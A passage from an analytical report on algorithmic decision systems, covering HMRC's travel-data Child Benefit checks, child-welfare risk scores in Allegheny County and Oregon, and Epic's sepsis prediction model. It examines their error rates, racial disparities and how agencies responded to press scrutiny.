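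The Spanish route was also the slowest, taking seven years from the first request to the ruling. At the end of 2025 the government still hadn't handed over the code, and Civio listed enforcing the judgment among its tasks for 2026.

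## British Child Benefit checks based on travel records

In autumn 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped Child Benefit payments to 23,794 families because airline records suggested that they had left the country. About 60 percent of them still qualified. The first reports appeared on October 26, and within days HMRC stopped opening cases and changed its procedure.

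HMRC's fraud check used a fixed rule, not machine learning. Like Robodebt, it compared two sets of records and left people to disprove the result. Unlike most agencies, HMRC determined the eligibility of nearly everyone it had flagged. The share it had found ineligible rose from 4 percent in December to 39 percent in July, so the early figures were a poor measure of how often the check was right.

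### How the match worked

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. With a few exceptions, claimants have to live in the UK, but HMRC may not hear from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday. HMRC estimates that it overpays £270 million a year, or 2 percent of its spending on the benefit. One of the most common reasons is that claimants move abroad without telling HMRC.

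The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, receives passenger details from airlines. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent it the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and got back those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC staff then checked the payroll records that employers file and dropped the 12 percent who were evidently still working in Britain. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove where they lived.

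HMRC found 61 percent of them ineligible, compared with about 50 percent in its other Child Benefit checks. It calculated that a full program would save £14 for every £1 it cost; the government normally expects £3. These figures come from *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, which is the fullest account of what went wrong.

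### Why it flagged people who had never left

Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the records show who intended to fly. One woman lost her benefit over a flight she had missed because she was in intensive care with sepsis. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a family who booked a trip to Portugal for October 2023 but couldn't go because of a serious illness. HMRC wrote to them about the trip two years later.

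The match also covered only flights. If someone flew out and came home by ferry or train, the records showed a departure and no return. The problem was worst in Northern Ireland, where many people fly through Dublin because it is cheaper and has more flights. They finish the journey by bus across a border with no passport checks.

The Detail, a Northern Irish investigative website, broke the story. Its *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (2025) describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy from Belfast and returned through Dublin. She had a full-time job, and her son, who hadn't traveled with her, had 98 percent attendance at school. Another parent, Mark Toal, came home from a family holiday in England through Dublin in 2022, and HMRC asked him for the boarding passes.

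Toal's three-year-old trip came up because the search covered the previous five years, up from 12 months in the pilot. HMRC told the auditors that nobody had planned this change and that it noticed only after the launch. The longer window forced people to prove journeys they barely remembered and made HMRC more likely to flag a parent over a trip from before the child was born.

The Home Office had warned HMRC that travel data couldn't settle where someone lived, and the payroll check was the main safeguard against this. HMRC had planned to run the full program with experienced staff from another benefit. When they weren't available in time, it used temporary workers and judged the payroll check too complicated for them. At a workshop in May 2025, staff moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had been suspended. No senior official was in charge of the program, and HMRC didn't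 tell the cross-government board that was about to approve the wider use of the data.

Keeping the payroll check would have helped only some of the families. When HMRC later ran a simplified version on the open cases, the check cleared 5,327 families. HMRC confirmed by other means that another 8,829 were eligible, but it would probably have suspended payments to most of them even with the check. Payroll records don't cover people who are self-employed or live on benefits.

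HMRC's more damaging choice was to stop payments before asking families about their eligibility. It had done the same in the pilot, where 1,411 eligible families lost payments while they proved they were eligible. HMRC took the pilot's high share of ineligible claimants as support for suspending payments immediately. In its risk assessment, it rated the chance of wrongly flagging families as "remote" and the harm to them as "minimal," according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*, which draws on documents released under freedom-of-information law.

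The pilot had also shown a clear problem in Northern Ireland. The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* revealed that the match flagged 129 families there, of whom only 28 had left. That is an error rate of 78 percent, against 46 percent for the UK as a whole. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, later suggested to MPs that the pilot may have included too few Northern Irish cases to reveal the problem. But chance almost never produces a gap that large in 129 cases, so splitting the results by region would have exposed it.

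### What HMRC knew before the first reports

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August and more each week from the middle of September.

| Week beginning | New enquiries | Calls from claimants |
|---|---|---|
| September 22 | 2,520 | 403 |
| September 29 | 3,607 | 1,131 |
| October 6 | 4,024 | 1,486 |
| October 13 | 4,599 | 2,156 |
| October 20 | 5,240 | 2,798 |
| October 27 | 743 | 3,205 |
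| November 3 | 0 | 2,803 |

HMRC says the rising number of calls alerted it to a problem around the middle of October. A minister gave MPs the same date in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026), and said HMRC told Treasury ministers in late October. HMRC's account is believable because the table shows that calls nearly tripled in a week at the end of September, much faster than the number of open cases grew. However, The Detail reports that HMRC changed nothing until The Detail and the *Guardian* had exposed the problem.

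Both accounts fit the weekly figures. HMRC may well have known by mid-October, but it still opened more enquiries in the week of October 20 than in any other. On the last day of that week, Sunday, October 26, The Irish Times' *Northern Irish parents have child support payments frozen in error* (2025) also carried the Toals' story. New enquiries fell by 86 percent the following week, and then to zero. Claimants' phone calls had revealed the fault, but the timing suggests publicity made HMRC stop so abruptly. HMRC might have stopped soon anyway, since MPs were complaining too, but at its late-October pace it would have stopped payments to about 3,000 more eligible families each week.

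HMRC also conceded more as the coverage grew. In its first statement to The Detail, it apologized to "a small number of customers in Northern Ireland" and promised to check payroll records before suspending anyone's benefit. Its press office said it had found no wider problem. The reporters then found cases in Britain. One was Simon Pilbrow, a supermarket worker. He had flown from Heathrow to Vienna in 2023 and back to Heathrow five days later, but HMRC had no record of his return.

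Days after the first story, HMRC announced that it would give every family a month to reply before suspending their payments, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. This did more than undo the summer's mistakes, because even the pilot had suspended payments before giving families time to reply.

Advice NI, a charity that HMRC funds to help people with tax and benefits, learned of the checks before publication, when The Detail contacted it. The charity said it could have warned HMRC about the risk to families in Northern Ireland.

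### How 4 percent became 39 percent

In January 2026 John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, updated the Treasury Committee, the MPs who oversee his department. By the end of December HMRC had restored payments to 17,048 families, or 71 percent, as Dunton (2026) reported in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. It had found only 1,109 claimants ineligible, just under 5 percent. A quick reading of those two figures would suggest that the check was nearly always wrong.

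The letter Marks (2026) sent to the committee that September contains corrected monthly figures, rounded. The last column is calculated from these rounded figures.

| End of month | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible as share of closed cases | Ineligible as share of all 23,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% | 3% |
| November | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 8% | 4% |
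| December | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% | 4% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% | 21% |
| February | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% | 40% |
| July (to the 27th) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% | 39% |

The share rose because eligible people's cases closed first. Parents who still lived in Britain had good reason to phone as soon as the money stopped, and HMRC used payroll records to clear thousands more by mid-November. People who had emigrated were less likely to answer. HMRC could not rule against them until the deadline, which it had extended by four weeks, so most of those decisions came in January and February.

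The order of the cases explains the jump in ineligible claimants, but the figures had another problem. HMRC had reported 14,994 families confirmed as eligible at the end of November and 17,048 at the end of December. The July total is only 14,400, and closing more cases shouldn't reduce it. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter Marks sent in March, explains that HMRC had found recording errors in which it had included cases that it had assessed but never opened.

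A reporter can handle unfinished cases by giving a range for the share of people who are ineligible. The low end is the share if every open case turns out eligible, and the high end is the share if none does. Marks's January figures, with 1,109 people ineligible and 5,600 cases open, give a range of 5 to 28 percent. The outcome of 39 percent lies outside that range only because HMRC's figures were wrong. The corrected figures for the same date give 4 to 46 percent, which is as precise as anyone could have been at the time.

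The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted* used the November count of 14,994 eligible families. Its headline figure was close to the final 60 percent, partly by luck, because HMRC had overcounted eligible families by about 4,200 but then cleared about 3,600 more. The article also reported that only 4.3 percent of the families had claimed wrongly, which was far too low. The Detail said that thousands of cases were still open, but it expected the count of eligible families to rise and didn't warn that the ineligible count might rise much more.

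HMRC overestimated how many of the suspensions were correct. It told reporters it was confident that most were, and an internal document forecast 64 percent, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

Early reports understated the problem in Northern Ireland. HMRC said it had suspended payments to 346 families there, and The Detail applied the pilot's error rate to estimate that about 270 of them were eligible. HMRC later corrected the count to 826 families. Of these, 744 (90 percent) were eligible, almost three times The Detail's estimate.

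Even the final figures are somewhat uncertain. To clear the backlog, HMRC let people confirm by phone, without documents, that they still lived in the country, so a few who had left may have kept the benefit. HMRC also ended payments to people who never answered, some of whom may have missed the letter. In the pilot, about 14 percent of the people HMRC first found ineligible later had the decision overturned.

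### The restart and the compensation

After an apology from Marks in November and a critical internal audit in December, HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, opening 50 new cases a week and then 100. It again checked payroll records first. The Home Office added ferry and Channel Tunnel records to the match, and HMRC excluded people from Northern Ireland who had traveled to Ireland. Families now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and another month before it makes a final decision. They need two kinds of evidence instead of four. The 73-question form, which HMRC used to send for travel to most European countries, now goes to only a few people as a follow-up.

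The National Audit Office published its report on June 24, and HMRC accepted all its recommendations. HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by late July, and by September 2 the checks were a normal part of its work. HMRC repaired the checks after voluntarily halting them for about four months, and no court was involved.

Marks told the committee that almost half of the cases closed since the restart had ended in a finding of ineligibility, compared with 39 percent in the first round. Targeting has not improved much. The payroll check now removes people before HMRC counts them, and without the payroll cases the first round's share was also about half. The new figure is based on about 650 closed cases and may still rise, since the people who answer quickly are again likely to be the eligible ones. People whom HMRC wrongly flags are clearly treated better now, because they keep their money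 if they answer in time.

HMRC backdated the payments it had wrongly stopped. By April 2026 it had also paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about one in 280 of the families it had wrongly suspended, at an average of £63 each. HMRC cited the low total as a sign that claimants had not fared too badly. This is weak evidence, because HMRC offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress, and most parents who had got their money back probably didn't want to send it more paperwork. A family with two children had been losing about £45 a week, and HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long the average family had waited. The Dutch government, by contrast, offered €500 to every student whom inspectors had visited, even if the visit had cost the student nothing.

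HMRC now expects the program to save less than the roughly £350 million over five years that helped to justify it. To make up some of the difference, it is considering a longer search period, which contributed to the problems in 2025. This time it promises not to open cases where the absence came before the family's claim.

### Machine-learning checks on Universal Credit

The dispute over the machine-learning checks that the Department for Work and Pensions runs on Universal Credit has been slower and less conclusive. A parent in Belfast could prove HMRC wrong with a payslip, but testing a model for bias takes figures that the department holds. The internal analysis that campaigners got released in 2024 showed disparities between groups but didn't settle the argument. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023,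 how many of those referrals had proved right, and how the rates differed between groups. The written answer of October 22, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that the department doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation." Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, with staff making all the decisions. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether people are getting the right amount and can uncover fraud. Both statements can be true, because a review isn't formally a fraud investigation and a member of staff has to act before anyone is accused, but the difference may not matter much to the claimant. In December Disability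 News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reported that the department had repeatedly reviewed the claim of a woman with a history of suicidal thoughts.

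## Child-welfare risk scores in Pennsylvania and Oregon

Robodebt, DUO's score and the HMRC checks involved different laws, reporters and governments, so it is hard to tell why one agency stopped quickly and another didn't. Two American child-welfare agencies are easier to compare. On April 29, 2022, the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation of a risk score used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Less than three weeks later, Oregon told its staff that it would drop its own score, which it had modeled on Allegheny's. Allegheny still uses its score.

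### How the Allegheny score works

Pennsylvania law requires Allegheny County to investigate every report of child abuse. For reports of neglect, such as a filthy home or missed medical care, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide.

The screener gathers information and forms an opinion before running the tool, which searches county records on everyone in the report, including past child-welfare cases, jail and court records, and use of public mental health services. Race isn't an input. The tool estimates the chance that a court will remove each child from home within two years if the county investigates. The screener sees a single score from 1 to 20, for the child with the highest estimated risk.

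For scores of 18 and above, the screener sees a warning instead of a number if at least one child is 16 or younger. The county then investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception. Since November 2018 a similar notice has recommended closing some low-scoring reports. In all other cases the screener sees the number and decides. The investigators who visit the family never see it. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes these rules. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool.

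The Allegheny tool predicts removals rather than neglect, a weakness similar to that of COMPAS, which predicts arrests rather than crimes. A removal depends on what investigators and judges decide. The county also has far more data on families who use public services. One screener said that a family on welfare would get a higher risk score than a comparable family with private insurance, "because those people go to private therapists."

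The score can also miss facts that are obvious to a screener. Researchers watched a screener handle a report that scored 20, about a family with a long history of county services. The screener wanted to close it because the child was already locked up and a home visit would achieve nothing. This example and the previous one are from *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022).

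### The Carnegie Mellon figures

AP reporters Sally Ho and Garance Burke spent more than a year cultivating sources to get research on the tool, according to the Associated Press's *Racial disparity in algorithm for child neglect*. They didn't test the tool themselves but relied mainly on evidence from Cheng's team, based largely at Carnegie Mellon University, which had received its data from the county. Their article, which the Pulitzer Center also published as *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), reported that the tool had marked 32.5 percent of Black children for "mandatory" investigation, compared with 20.8 percent of white children.

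Those figures cover only the highest scores, so they don't show the shares of children that the tool alone would have sent to investigation. The researchers estimated those shares by assuming that the county investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and no others. The table uses the corrected data from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

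| Share of children | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated before the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Marked "mandatory" by the tool (August 2016 to May 2018) | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |
| Tool alone would have investigated (same period) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Investigated by screeners using the tool (same period) | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

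The third row probably overstates the tool's disparity a little. The researchers chose 15 as the cutoff partly because, in their original data, it led to about as many investigations as the screeners had ordered. In the corrected data, it leads to investigations of about 59 percent of children instead of 47 percent. A stricter cutoff would be a fairer comparison, but the gap at a cutoff of 18 is still 11.7 points, well above the screeners' 7.1.

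The screeners disagreed with the score about a third of the time. Even for "mandatory" cases, supervisors overrode the tool for 21 percent of children in the original data. Some screeners said they deliberately adjusted for people reporting Black families too readily. Others said they never considered race and gave more weight to the facts of the report.

The AP mentioned that screeners had reduced the disparity, but its article led with the tool's flags, while the researchers made the reduction the title of their paper. Allegheny County published a rebuttal on May 9. An older version of the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page also lists a May 24 note, which the county describes as the researchers' response to "inaccuracies" in the AP's account of their work.

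The AP couldn't find a family that the tool had marked for investigation. Family court records are sealed, and the county doesn't tell parents their scores. One lawyer recalled hearing a social worker discuss a mother's score in court around 2018. That case ended with foster care, but the lawyer never learned whether the score had affected it.

### Whether screeners were fairer without the score

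Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, called the research a "hypothetical scenario" because the tool has never made decisions alone. That is a fair objection to the third row of the table. She also argued that the score limits the effect of screeners' personal biases. A year earlier, WITF's *Computer program aimed at predicting child abuse debated* (2021) had reported the county's view that, before the tool, screeners often leaned toward the wrong decision.

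The table partly supports her. The racial gap in investigations was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 points with it, so the tool doesn't seem to have widened the gap, but it didn't clearly narrow it. The developers' own unpublished analysis, which the county gave to the AP, found no statistically significant effect on the gap.

The county also complained that the researchers had used the wrong data. It sent them a new dataset on April 27, two days before the AP published, and they reran the whole analysis. Their main findings held up, but one result reversed. In the old data, the tool was right for 51.0 percent of children and the screeners for 46.5 percent. In the new data, the screeners were right for 50.4 percent and the tool for 48.4 percent. The researchers withdrew any claim about which was more accurate. Accuracy is hard to define here because an investigation can lead to the removal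 that the tool predicts.

The best evidence for the county came four years later, when Rittenhouse and colleagues compared reports from before and after the tool's introduction, going back to 2010. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child, and that gap shrank by 3.3 points afterward. The gap in removals within three months shrank by about half, or 1.7 points, though that estimate is less certain.

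Most of the change came from reports with the highest scores. Among these, screeners had been 9.2 percentage points more likely to investigate when a Black child was involved, and the tool reduced this gap by 6.0 points. The "mandatory" flag, which the AP presented as the problem, probably helped to narrow the gap by pushing screeners to investigate high-scoring white families at closer to the rate for high-scoring Black ones. This made investigation rates more equal but did little for Black families who think the county investigates them too often.

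This study calls for caution because two of its three authors built the tool, and they disclose interests in a data consultancy. The overall gap in screening also widened again in later years, and the improvement lasted only among the highest scores. But *Better Together* (2025) also found that racial disparities fell, in its case among low-risk children, when screeners at another agency received a similar score for a random selection of reports. Black children made up only 4 percent of the children in that agency's caseload, so the result may not carry over to Pittsburgh.

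Screeners also seem to resist bad scores. A technical fault gave some of them wrong scores for well over a year, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

Overall, the evidence supports the county's claim that screeners were no fairer on their own, but it doesn't show that the score is fair. An audit by the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group found that the tool's design could produce unequal rates of investigation, and that some of its designers' technical choices were really policy decisions.

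### Oregon's replacement

Oregon's Department of Human Services introduced its Safety at Screening Tool in 2018. According to a 2019 report by Oregon DHS, the agency adapted the method from Allegheny but used only its own child-welfare records. Screeners saw two scores, each from 1 to 4, for every child. One estimated the risk of removal if the agency investigated, and the other estimated the risk of a new investigation if it didn't.

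Oregon had also tried harder than Allegheny to correct for race. The tool's designers argued that leaving race out achieves little, because other inputs, such as the number of past reports, can stand in for it. They set different cutoffs for different racial and ethnic groups to reduce differences in error rates, the kind of disparity ProPublica found in COMPAS.

The AP's April article covered Oregon in a few paragraphs and gave no evidence that its tool was biased. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, had already raised concerns about the state's algorithms, and after the article he contacted the department again to ask about racial bias. On May 19 the deputy director, Lacey Andresen, told staff that after "extensive analysis" the hotline would stop using the tool at the end of June, to reduce disparities. Ho and Burke (2022) were the first to report the decision, on June 2, in *Oregon dropping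 AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*.

The department's spokesman, Jake Sunderland, gave a more technical reason, which was that the algorithm didn't work with Structured Decision Making, a screening process that Oregon was adopting and many other agencies already used. He said officials had been thinking about a change for a long time, but wouldn't explain why they had chosen this one or what disparities they had found. Tools of this type are usually checklists that staff fill in to estimate risk, so Oregon continued to assess risk after giving up machine learning.

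Twenty days is a short time to choose a new process for a whole state, so Sunderland was probably right that the plan predated the article. The AP's story and Wyden's questions may have sped it up, and they gave officials a reason to present it as a matter of racial equity. The state abandoned the tool, but this is hard to call a correction because nobody outside the agency had shown that the tool was doing harm. The announcement, as the AP reported it, included no plan to review past investigations.

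### Federal complaints and later versions in Allegheny

The AP's reporting brought federal scrutiny to Allegheny County's tool. Several people filed civil rights complaints about it in the fall of 2022. Two sources said Justice Department lawyers had cited the AP investigation when urging them to complain about possible bias against disabled people, according to WESA (2023).

The Justice Department then began investigating whether the county's use of the tool discriminated against people with disabilities or other protected groups, according to an AP story carried by ABC 17 News. The story was about Lauren and Andrew Hackney, who have developmental disabilities. They had taken their baby daughter to the hospital when she refused to eat, and the county placed her in foster care, where she remained more than a year later. Youth Today reported that she had arrived at the hospital severely dehydrated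 and malnourished, so the county might well have acted without any score. The Hackneys suspected that the tool had singled them out, but they had no way to check. The department doesn't appear to have announced a result, and the research on race doesn't show whether the tool discriminates against people with disabilities.

The county had revised the tool before the AP's story, but there is no sign that it has replaced the model since. The second version, in November 2018, stopped using data on welfare payments and food stamps. Ten months earlier, the county had publicly answered criticism from Virginia Eubanks, whose book argued that such tools penalize the poor. The book may have influenced this change, given the timing, though the county had defended using the data by saying that benefits lowered the score for 45 percent of families. A third version followed in July 2019 and was still the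 latest that Rittenhouse and colleagues described in their 2026 study.

In 2022 Dalton said she was considering adding private insurance data, which would have given the tool more data on better-off families. Larimer County, Colorado, planned to let parents see their scores from a similar tool, but Dalton opposed doing so in Allegheny County because she worried that parents would avoid services they needed. In October 2026 the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page still described the tool as part of the screening process. On the scale used for the other cases, the outcome of the AP's investigation in Allegheny was no change.

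### Why one agency stopped

Ownership of the tools explains little of the difference between Oregon and Allegheny County. Oregon built its tool in-house, and Allegheny hired university researchers to build one. Neither relied on a vendor's secret formula, as Broward County did with COMPAS, and either could have stopped using its tool.

The tool was not obviously harder to remove in Allegheny than in Oregon, either. Both agencies had built the scores into screeners' daily work, and Oregon's staff had to confirm that they had read the scores before making a decision. Allegheny's tool had more power, since its highest scores led to an investigation by default. But Allegheny's screeners had worked without the tool until 2016, and they ignored it often enough to suggest that they could work without it again.

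Local evidence made a bigger difference. Allegheny had commissioned outside evaluations of the tool's introduction and its effects, and an ethical review that approved it. The evaluation of its effects found mixed results, but Dalton could cite it. The county had also shared its data with independent researchers, which let the AP report on the tool in detail and later let others defend it. Oregon had published how its tool worked, but the department declined to discuss the tool's effects when reporters asked.

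Political pressure can't be the whole explanation, because Allegheny faced more of it. Its pressure came from the Justice Department, which can take a county to court, while Oregon's came from a senator, who can ask a state agency questions. But Oregon's agency was already in trouble. The governor had put it under a crisis oversight board, and it was about to hire its eighth child-welfare director in six years. Months before the AP's article, it had also paused a second algorithm, for deciding when foster children could go home.

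Allegheny's leadership was much more stable than Oregon's and had more to lose. Dalton had helped introduce the tool, and the county was advising other agencies on how to build their own. Giving it up would have meant admitting that a nationally known project had failed, when the evidence didn't show that. Oregon's officials had a replacement ready, and probably few of them had staked their reputations on the old tool.

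## Sepsis alerts in hospitals and care forecasts at an insurer

The systems in the cases so far were all run by government bodies, but STAT, an American health and medicine newsroom, investigated two products from private companies. In July 2021 it reported on Epic Systems software that warns hospitals which patients may be developing sepsis. In 2023 it reported on nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used to forecast how long patients would need care after leaving the hospital. Epic released a new model in 2022, which independent researchers have since tested. UnitedHealth denies that its tool makes decisions and is still fighting a lawsuit over it.

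### What the sepsis model predicts

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 percent rise in mortality. But while sepsis is developing, doctors often can't tell it from other illnesses.

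In 2021, more than half of American hospitals and health systems used electronic records sold by Epic. The company released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model uses data already in the record to give each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts staff to check the patient.

Epic told hospitals that the model had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who will develop sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who won't. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

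### The test at the University of Michigan

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published the first prominent outside test of the sepsis prediction tool in June 2021. They compared its scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, ignoring any score that came after a doctor had acted. The AUROC was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

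At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 of the stays, of which only 843 (12 percent) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or two-thirds. Staff were already treating most of the cases it caught. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 flagged stays.

Epic's reply, covered in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, was partly about thresholds, which hospitals can set. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed cases. No choice of threshold changes the model's AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC measures performance across all thresholds.

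The gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's came mostly from how each defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a doctor intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so if a doctor suspected an infection and ordered antibiotics, the score could go up, and Epic's method could count that as a successful prediction. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

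Another Michigan team tested this directly, using only data from before patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. The model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A separate team found AUROCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies covering more than 900,000 patients and got an AUROC of 0.65, well below the range that Epic had advertised.

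A model that ranks patients poorly can still do some good. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, announced that in a randomized trial in its emergency department, patients whose caregivers saw the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of the hospital. The trial is better evidence than the figures Epic cited, a 22 percent fall in sepsis deaths at one hospital system and 7 percent at another. When a hospital starts looking harder for sepsis, it also finds milder cases, so its sepsis death rate falls even if treatment hasn't improved.

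### What STAT added

The Michigan study reported the flaw a month before STAT's investigation, which showed that the problem extended beyond Michigan. Employees of several major health systems told STAT that the model routinely failed to spot sepsis in advance and often raised false alarms. Some hospitals saw benefits after refining the model, but this took them at least a year.

STAT also found a reason so many hospitals had adopted a model that few outsiders had tested. Since 2017 Epic had run an "honor roll" that paid health systems for using predictive algorithms and making other upgrades, and some received as much as $1 million. Becker's, a trade publication, summarized the findings in *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic replied that the program was voluntary, that it didn't charge for the sepsis model, and that a hospital could qualify with another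 company's model or one of its own. Even so, the payments made wide adoption weak evidence that hospitals thought the model worked.

Regulators weren't checking either. Hospitals themselves had to find out whether models like this worked on their patients, MedCity News (2021) reported.

### Epic's new version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model to customers in August 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* described the changes, drawing on company documents. Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before using it on patients. It also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders.

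The type of model also changed between versions, from a regression to a long series of small decision trees. The regression added up weighted inputs, using the same weights at every hospital. Each tree is trained to correct the errors of the ones before it, and a hospital can refit the trees to its own records.

The new target was Sepsis-3, an international definition based on signs of organ failure in a patient with a suspected infection. Epic said this definition didn't exist when it built the first model, according to Becker's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

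Johnson and colleagues classify the overhaul as a repair that followed independent investigations. But Epic says it began work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study and five before STAT's article. If that's right, neither publication prompted the overhaul. They may well have shaped it, since the changes closely address the main criticisms and development continued for just over a year after STAT's article. Epic said only that it wanted to improve the software.

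### Does the new version work?

Three independent tests of the second version appeared in 2026. The largest, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covers 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems, including Michigan's. Each system had trained the new model on its own patients and kept the old one running silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same people.

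Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, without showing anyone the scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used 31,951 visits to Tufts Medicine, near Boston, to test a copy that had not been trained locally, again without showing anyone the scores.

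| Test | Version | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | First | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | First | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | Second, trained locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | Second, trained locally | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tufts, 2024 | Second, not trained locally | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

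The second and third rows give the fairest comparison because the researchers set the threshold at each site so that both versions caught 60 percent of cases. The new version performed better than the old one at every site. The Michigan row uses a different definition of sepsis, so it isn't strictly comparable with the rest.

Most alerts are still false alarms, largely because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth, one of the four systems, the new model flagged only about 4 percent of patients without sepsis. But fewer than 2 percent of patients in the test developed it, so four out of five patients flagged didn't have it.

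The Sepsis-3 definition, as the researchers applied it in these tests, counts only patients for whom doctors ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so the data leave out sepsis that nobody recognized. In the four-system study, staff could also see the new model's alerts, so an alert might have prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then helped confirm it. The silent test at Mass General Brigham rules this out, and its result was just as good. The model's AUROC there held up when the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, an early sign that a doctor suspects sepsis.

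The new model also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who became septic in that hour and had no blood count, which removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Hospitals that are slow to run blood counts will benefit less from the model than its AUROC suggests.

The Tufts study raises the harder problem of how to evaluate a model that makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. Researchers usually evaluate such a model once per patient, using the highest score shortly before onset for patients who develop sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. If the model raises five false alarms about a patient on Monday and a correct one on Thursday, this method records one success.

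Tuttle and colleagues instead checked the scores every hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, close to the first version's in Michigan, and false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. The locally trained copies did much better when tested on individual predictions, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over periods of four to twelve hours. Local training may explain the higher AUROCs, but the studies calculated them differently, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

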